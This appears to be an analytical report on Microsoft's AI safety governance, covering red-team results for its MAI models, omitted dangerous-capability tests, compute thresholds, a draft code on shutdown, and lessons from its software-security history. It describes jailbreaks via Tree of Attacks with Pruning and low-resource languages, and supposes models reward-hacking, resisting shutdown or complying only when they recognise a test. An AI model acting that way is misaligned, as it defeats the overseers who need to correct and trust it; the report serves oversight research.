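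The AI Red Team and outside vendors also tested the model independently, focusing on areas where automated benchmarks are weakest. They found it vulnerable to Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated method that tries many versions of a request, drops the unpromising ones and refines the rest. They also got it to produce content in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft added training data for both problems and reports large improvements, though it says less widely used languages still need work.

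The internal testers worked mainly in English and did not test the model's use of tools, even though Microsoft had trained it to write and run code as an agent. The Red Team's alliance with universities could help with testing in other languages, since Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, lists regional experts among its partners.

### The tests that Microsoft left out

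In the technical report's account of independent red teaming, Microsoft AI says that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations were "out of scope for this release". The report's red-teaming chapter doesn't describe any such evaluation by Microsoft's own staff either.

The omission matters because the tests Microsoft did run mostly measure whether the model refuses. For example, Microsoft checked how often MAI-Thinking-1 responded safely to sensitive requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how often it wrongly refused harmless ones. MAI-Thinking-1 balanced the two better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and weapons were among the categories where it gained most. But refusals can hide a great deal of knowledge about weapons, and the omitted tests would have checked for that knowledge.

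Microsoft's own jailbreak results are a reason to run those tests. The 26.8% success rate is for attack prompts covering many kinds of harm, so it does not measure success on weapons questions specifically. But it does show that a determined user can often get an answer the developers tried to prevent. How dangerous that is depends on how good the answer is.

There is also a case for skipping the tests. Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with seven rival models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and at least one rival beat it on each. Anyone can download the weights of some of those rivals, such as Kimi K2.6. Since Microsoft's framework is based on how much a model adds to existing tools, a deeper assessment might well have found that MAI-Thinking-1 added little, but this is only a prediction from general benchmarks.

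### Why the framework may not have applied

Microsoft gives no reason for leaving the tests out. The model's size may be the reason, but this is an inference from the technical report and the framework, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. The framework now relies on legal thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

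where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how training should adjust it.

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI reports 34.7 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens in the main training phase and 3.55 trillion in the phases that followed. The estimate is therefore

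6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about 70% of the European threshold and 7% of the American ones. The thresholds count operations performed, and the model uses only a minority of its 962 billion parameters for any given token. Counting all of them would wrongly give almost 2 × 10^26, above every threshold.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. That stage would have to add about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43% of the earlier total, to take the model past the European threshold. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 chips. If they averaged a tenth of their peak speed, which is a guess, they would do that much computation in about four weeks, including the computation used to generate practice answers. MAI-Thinking-1 may therefore have been closer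 to the European threshold than the estimate suggests, or even over it, but it was almost certainly well below the American thresholds.

Even a model over the line would have received the missing tests only if the first screening had shown "frontier capabilities".

The 2025 scope rule would probably not have covered the model either. MAI-Thinking-1 is far short of that rule's compute trigger, and Microsoft had little reason to expect frontier capabilities as the 2025 text defined them. The model scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 84.2%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft described the model as the first product of a process for continual improvement, which could suggest that it was aiming for the frontier, but that description concerns its ambitions for later models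 more than its expectations for this one.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety and says that the company built the model according to "Humanist Superintelligence principles". It gives no framework rating and does not say that the framework did not apply, though a model card would be a natural place for either. Several headings, including acceptable use policy and training time, contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information. Microsoft limited the first release to a private preview for customers who requested access, so it kept some control over who used the model.

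If the inference is right, Microsoft followed its framework when it skipped the tests. In that case, the decision shows a good deal about how much the framework requires, though little about whether staff obey it. Microsoft had years of experience in reviewing AI and released a model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its rules apparently did not require it to check how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

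### The cybersecurity model

Microsoft treated MAI-Cyber-1-Flash quite differently, although the model is much smaller. The model card, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 137 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. The model finds flaws in software, identifies which are serious and writes fixes. By the same formula, a model of this size would reach the European threshold only after training on about 330 trillion tokens, ten times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 received, so MAI-Cyber-1-Flash almost certainly fell outside the framework's legal trigger.

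MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is also derived from MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft fine-tuned it from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model that Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes as based on MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a general model, without structured tests of dangerous capabilities, and within about two months it was testing this specialised descendant for its ability to develop attacks.

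The AI Red Team's assessment had four parts:

- Staff ran benchmarks on malware generation, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing a complete exploit and carrying out long tasks. They did this on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet or to Microsoft's working systems.
- An automated system attacked the model's safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations.
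- Security experts tried by hand to bring out the model's abilities and put it in realistic workflows, looking for harmless-seeming outputs that someone could combine into something more serious.
- An independent third party made its own assessment and reported no findings of critical severity.

Parts of this resemble the framework's deeper assessment, and the card uses some of the framework's terms, including "leading indicators" and "capability elicitation". However, the shared terms don't show that staff were following the framework, because its leading indicators are general abilities such as reasoning, while the Red Team's were specific to cyberattacks. The card gives no rating from low to critical, and Microsoft doesn't publish the Red Team's benchmark results or name the third party.

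| | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards | Over 2,170 scenarios by hand, plus about 9,500 jailbreak prompts | Automated attacks drawing on over a million conversations, plus work by hand |
| Structured dangerous-capability tests | Out of scope | For cyberattacks |
| Outside testers | Vendors | An independent third party |
| Framework rating in the model card | None | None |
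| First release | Private preview by request | Approved customers of one security product |

The models' purposes most likely explain the difference. A model that Microsoft sells for finding software flaws has an obvious misuse, and reviewers who start from a product's use, as they do in the earlier program, would notice it immediately. This supports the argument that the earlier program prepared the company, since an experienced red team built a demanding assessment for a new danger, apparently without a legal threshold requiring it. Starting from use works less well for a general reasoning model. Nobody sells one for making weapons, so its stated purpose gives reviewers no reason to check whether it could help make them.

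Microsoft also limits access to the model, which Microsoft AI's product page describes as "available only to verified defenders through MDASH", the company's system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* reports that the company used its existing process to vet customers instead of releasing the model publicly. Microsoft had already taken this approach with Custom Neural Voice.

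Microsoft trained the model to prefer caution, so it may refuse a legitimate defender whose request is ambiguous. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with weapons, violence or harm to children. The company says it may relax the caution as it learns more, but it doesn't specify what evidence it would want first.

### Testing the model and testing the system

MDASH combines several AI models with more than 100 specialised agents. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports that the small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, can handle up to 90% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the hardest 10%. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that the small model does roughly 95% of the work. Together, the two models scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects.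 According to Axios, the benchmark measures whether an AI can produce a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw, and competing models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored around 83%.

The small model scored far lower on its own. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests attacks on real web applications, and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write exploits for the core of an operating system, ordinary programs and browsers. Someone who read only these results would conclude that the model was of little use to an attacker.

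That conclusion would be unreliable for two reasons. First, Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, which had already had safety training, so some of the failures may be refusals. Second, the model is designed to work with other models. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with this one, the system's CyberGym score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%, cutting its failures by about two-thirds.

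The gap between those sets of scores doesn't measure what the combination adds, because CyberGym and ExploitGym are different tests and Microsoft gives no CyberGym score for the small model alone. GPT-5.4 might be handling most of the difficult work. The scores do show that one component's weak result is a poor guide to how a system that includes it will perform.

Microsoft AI reports that the Red Team's experts examined the model in realistic workflows, which partly addresses this problem. It does not describe a test in which a hostile customer tries to use all of MDASH to attack someone else's software. For now, the main protection against such an attack comes from the product, which vets customers, keeps their data separate and runs code in closed environments with no internet access. Those controls would not stop someone who stole the model and connected it to different agents.

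The framework's elicitation work could cover such combinations, but neither model was likely to enter the process, because GPT-5.4 was developed by OpenAI and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was probably too small.

### MAI-Base-2 and the November models

It is much harder to argue that the next model falls outside the framework. On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished the initial training of MAI-Base-2, also called MAI-2 Base. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. It will be the basis of the company's next generation of models.

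Two rough estimates from those figures suggest that the training run exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 80 billion active parameters crosses that threshold after about 21 trillion tokens, and Microsoft used 30 trillion in the main training of the previous base model. On the hardware side, 16,000 chips with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 38 days. Microsoft reports using 35% of the available capacity in one important part of the model. If the whole run matched that, the total would be around 4.6 × 10^25. To stay under the threshold, the chips would have had to average below 8% of their peak.

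MAI-Base-2 is therefore very likely to be the first of these models that European law presumes to pose systemic risk. It may also approach the American thresholds. The chips run about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, so if training used it, the total would be near 9 × 10^25. California and New York also count later reinforcement learning toward their thresholds.

If Microsoft plans to offer MAI-Base-2 in Europe, staff should have completed the framework's first two screenings by the time the model was announced. So far, Microsoft has mainly publicised the model's efficiency. The framework says the company will share results publicly, but Microsoft has a reasonable excuse for waiting because customers cannot yet use the base model. The safety documents for the first products built on it will show whether the screening took place and what it found.

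Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that the model was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Even the 2025 scope rule might have covered the model, because Microsoft titled its post about it "Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI".

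Legal thresholds based on training compute can become less reliable measures of a model's ability as training becomes more efficient. Microsoft says that MAI-Base-2 uses compute 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1. If so, a new model trained with just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP could match one that would have needed 6 to 13 times as much compute under the older method.

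This may already matter for smaller models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), which announced seven more on 17 November, presents them largely in terms of quality and price. MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of real-world vulnerability discovery at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's product listing, *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), gives the scores Microsoft reported as 92.3% for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra on half the reasoning budget. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data.

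If these comparisons hold up, Microsoft's inexpensive models are now close to the best available in programming and cybersecurity, both of which the framework treats as possible sources of severe risk. Whether the framework covers these models depends largely on how much computing they used and which models they descend from. Microsoft has again restricted the cybersecurity model, which is due to replace its predecessor in the company's security products from mid-December.

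### Who tests the models that Microsoft sells for others

Much of the advanced AI that Microsoft sells still comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies are responsible for testing their models for dangerous capabilities, under their own safety frameworks and laws that place the main duties on the developer. Microsoft's framework applies to their models only if Microsoft retrains them heavily.

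This division of work makes some sense. A developer has the weights, can test versions without safety training and can change the model if the results are bad. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also scored well above Microsoft's in SaferAI's comparison. A company that only sells access would duplicate much of this effort if it repeated every test.

Microsoft is still responsible for what it builds around the models. Under its Standard, Copilot counts as Microsoft's own development whichever company's model it runs on, and staff can add filters on Foundry. The AI Red Team can also examine the models themselves. Tori Westerhoff, one of its researchers, says in Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* that its work covers anything "from a product feature to a system to a copilot to a frontier model". According to the article, the team also studies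 loss-of-control situations. This shows what the team can do, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to testing each outside model before selling it.

Microsoft once had a stronger arrangement for OpenAI's models, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with OpenAI that let Microsoft take part in release decisions. Microsoft's description of the board dates from 2023, and the board had no authority over Anthropic. Microsoft may still know more about OpenAI's models than an ordinary reseller would. 凤凰网 reports that Suleyman based the comparisons with MAI-Base-2 on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. This information could help reviewers if they have access to it.

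Responsibility for testing is hardest to divide for MDASH, which combines OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with Microsoft's agents and tools. Each company can test its own model, but only Microsoft can test the combined product. Microsoft's general AI rules should require a review of that product, but its rules for severe risk do not clearly require one.

### A draft code on shutdown and human control

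In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), on a code of conduct for its MAI models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in THE Journal that month, describes the draft's main rules. Human control takes priority over a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

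The draft code is relevant to loss of control, for which the framework has no thresholds. The code doesn't set any either, because it describes how a model should behave, while a threshold would describe what a model can do. But it does give testers specific behavior to measure. They could order a model to stop in the middle of a long task and count how often it complied, or give it a task it could finish only by breaking a rule and see whether it gave up.

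Such tests would be most useful for models that act as agents, and training may encourage those models to break rules. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to fix software by rewarding solutions that passed. A model trained that way could learn to favor forbidden shortcuts unless the grading also checks how the model reached its answer.

The draft code came too late to shape the models that Microsoft released in June and July. Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published the draft, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the code is a proposal about future models. Good test results would need the same caution as those from any other safety test, because a model that recognised the test might accept a shutdown during it but resist one elsewhere.

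## What Microsoft's software security program shows about early process

Microsoft has spent more than two decades trying to make its engineers take the neglected danger of insecure software seriously, and it modeled its AI governance partly on that work. It launched its process for building secure software in 2004, and the record since then includes early success and a severe failure in 2023.

### The memo of 2002 and the rules that followed

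In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, and gave him the book *Writing Secure Code*. Gates read it within days. Their colleague Craig Mundie wanted the company to focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all full-time employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", in which he told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

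The memo came late. The Register, which printed it, complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to stop malicious attachments from launching automatically in its email program, Outlook. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that people should judge Microsoft by what it achieved, and warned that progress toward trustworthiness is harder to measure than progress on performance or features.

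Microsoft began with "security pushes", in which whole product teams took training, reviewed their code and looked for weaknesses. In *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"*, a piece promoting its methods, Microsoft puts the cost of training more than 13,000 Windows employees at over $200 million. In July 2004 it launched the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spread this work across a product's whole development. The SDL became mandatory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organisations. Stand-alone games for young children were exempt.

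Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what it required. Several steps have close relatives in Microsoft's AI governance.

| Stage | What the SDL required | Closest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The central security team assigns an adviser, who stays with the product until release | Responsible AI champions, who work inside product groups |
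| Design | Threat modeling: the team lists what the software must protect, how an attacker could reach it and how likely harm is, then chooses defences | Impact assessments; the frontier framework's risk models |
| Coding | Automated scans, code review by hand, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to find errors | Automated tests for harmful output |
| Before release | The central team carries out a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is finished | Review by experts from outside the product team |
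| After release | Staff investigate reported flaws and look for ways to prevent similar ones | Monitoring and incident response |

Engineers also had to take security training every year, because attacks kept changing.

The central team considered threat modeling the most valuable step. It valued penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack nearly finished software, much less. If such a test found many flaws, the earlier steps had failed, and the product team was supposed to repeat them as well as fix the flaws. Lipner and Howard present this as the team's opinion and offer no measurements to support it.

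Red teaming is the closest AI equivalent of penetration testing, and Microsoft relied on it heavily for MAI-Thinking-1, though it used the results in further training, in line with the SDL. Microsoft's frontier framework received its lowest score in SaferAI's comparison for identifying possible disasters in advance, the equivalent of threat modeling.

### Fewer flaws in Windows Server 2003

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system developed with most of the SDL's steps. Microsoft released 24 security bulletins for it, compared with 62 for Windows 2000, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, a fall of 61%. In an interview with Microsoft's press service, Howard gave a similar figure of 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year after release. An earlier post on Microsoft's website, from shortly before the product's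 first anniversary, compared 9 bulletins with 40, a fall of 78%. The counts evidently used different rules, but all three show a large improvement.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 62 bulletins and 24. If bulletins arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard error of the difference would be about √(62 + 24), or 9.3, and the actual difference of 38 is about four times that. Ordinary software flaws are common enough that a company can learn within a year or two whether its process is working.

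The figures are limited because Microsoft compiled them itself and bulletins cover only flaws that people have found. In 2005, Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for conclusive claims. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites some outside support from security researcher Dan Kaminsky, whose fuzz tests found significantly fewer vulnerabilities in later software. Overall, there is good evidence that the process reduced common flaws.

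### How an old key opened government email

In May and June 2023, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The Board was a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents and included members from the private sector.

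When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service trusts any token with a valid signature, so a thief who has the key can make passes to other people's accounts. Three things had to go wrong:

1. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how this happened and, when the Board finished its review, still did not know.
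2. The key still worked. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year, after a large cloud outage linked to the manual process for doing so. It had automated the process for business accounts only, and no alert told staff that a key was too old.
3. A key for consumer accounts also opened business accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had published both sets of keys in one place, but it had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.

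The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft was similarly slow to correct its false denial of the GPT-4 test in India.

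The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and blamed a series of decisions that gave too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it had never issued. Other cloud companies had better controls. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after a 2009 attack that it links to Storm-0558. Google replaced keys automatically where it could and relied as much as possible on tokens recorded in a database, so that its systems could recognise forgeries.

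The Board also quoted Gates's memo and found that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos". Its members were troubled by a second intrusion, disclosed in January 2024. Hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence gained access to sensitive corporate email and, later, to some of Microsoft's source code.

Good threat modeling might have caught the mix-up between consumer and business keys, which was a design error, but the decision to stop replacing keys was an operational one. The SDL that Lipner and Howard described was mainly for building secure software that customers would install. It had been in place for years when Microsoft began running government email in its own cloud, where one stolen key could expose many customers. An early process can keep reducing the flaws it was designed for while a larger danger develops outside its scope.

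A single intrusion cannot show whether the SDL made severe failures rarer, since nobody knows how many it prevented. The Board's findings are more informative than a count of disasters because the Board traced this intrusion to particular decisions, including some that rival companies had made differently.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report, it expanded the program and promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to put security ahead of all other features, much as Gates had asked 22 years earlier.

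This time Microsoft added more ways to hold people to the promise. In September 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the company had created a Cybersecurity Governance Council, appointed deputy security chiefs for its engineering divisions and made security part of every employee's performance review. Senior leaders were to check progress weekly. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes many of the changes as apparent responses to Storm-0558 and the Board.

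By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into its security program, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Thurrott, in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, was not impressed by Microsoft's claims about the program's size, because it had halted development of its core software in 2002 but not this time. The Board had recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved.

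The program's latest results are mostly measures of how widely Microsoft has applied its defences. In its November 2025 progress report, also titled *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft said that engineers' sentiment about security had risen nine points since early 2024, which is at least an attempt to measure culture. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that:

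- sign-in methods that resist phishing protect 99.97% of combinations of user and device at the company;
- Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps;
- 98.7% of credentials are isolated so that they do not work across the boundaries between systems.

The last figure is the most relevant to Storm-0558, which used a credential from one system to enter another. None of the figures shows how often serious attacks succeed. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives the year before. If that number has not changed, ten have yet to make significant progress more than two and a half years after the program began.

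### What security is worth in executive pay

Microsoft also tied part of its executives' bonuses to security. Its proxy statement shows that security determined 10% of Satya Nadella's annual cash incentive in fiscal 2025. The board scored him at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%.

The cash incentive tied to security was a small part of Nadella's pay. His target cash incentive was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million. Security's share of that was $750,000, and his score of 140% raised it to $1.05 million. Windows Central puts his total pay for the year at $96.5 million, about $84 million of it in stock, so a security score of zero would have reduced his pay by roughly 1%.

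The stock awards depended on revenue growth, with an adjustment for shareholder returns. Xbox content and services alone had a weight of 15%, which gave games far more influence over Nadella's pay than security had. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his pay fell about 6% the following year, to $90.6 million, and that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus.

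The bonus still serves as a signal inside the company, and losing it publicly would be embarrassing. AI safety has no such category. The proxy statement lists innovation, market share and customer trust among its examples of what the board may consider, but not responsible AI or severe risks from models.

### Lessons for AI governance

The SDL's early results support part of the case for Microsoft's AI program. A large company can change how thousands of engineers work, and mandatory steps backed by training and tools can reduce a common problem. Similar steps should make unfair errors and harmful chatbot replies less common.

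Stopping key replacements may have been sensible for a few weeks after the outage, but it became dangerous because nothing forced anyone to revisit the decision, and Microsoft never retired the old key. Version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard allowed a similar exception by letting a team that missed a release target launch with a plan to close the gap later. Such plans need a deadline, a named owner and an automatic alert when the deadline passes.

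Microsoft concludes in its July 2026 results that security foundations last only if staff validate them continuously rather than audit them periodically. Its frontier framework does not meet that standard, because staff repeat the direct tests for dangerous abilities only after someone notices a material change in a model's risks.

One objection is that security may be a poor guide to AI because it provides much better feedback. Attackers constantly probe Microsoft's systems, outside researchers publish the flaws they find, and victims of break-ins complain. This tends to expose neglect and show the company what to repair. Microsoft was replacing its other signing keys within weeks of the State Department's call.

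The difference is small for everyday misuse of AI, which people report often, and much larger for catastrophic risk. If staff stopped looking hard for weapons knowledge in new models, the test results would look reassuring and no customer would notice anything wrong.

But even with all that feedback, Microsoft left the 2016 key valid for more than two years after its planned retirement, and it had not made the changes its competitors made after attacks on identity systems in 2009 and 2011. If priorities can slip that far in security, they could slip further in AI before anyone found out.

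Microsoft could create some of the missing feedback itself. One team could train a harmless but hard-to-find skill into a copy of a model, and the company could record whether its testers found it. Repeating this every year would show whether the testers were getting better or worse at finding deliberately hidden skills, though not necessarily other skills.
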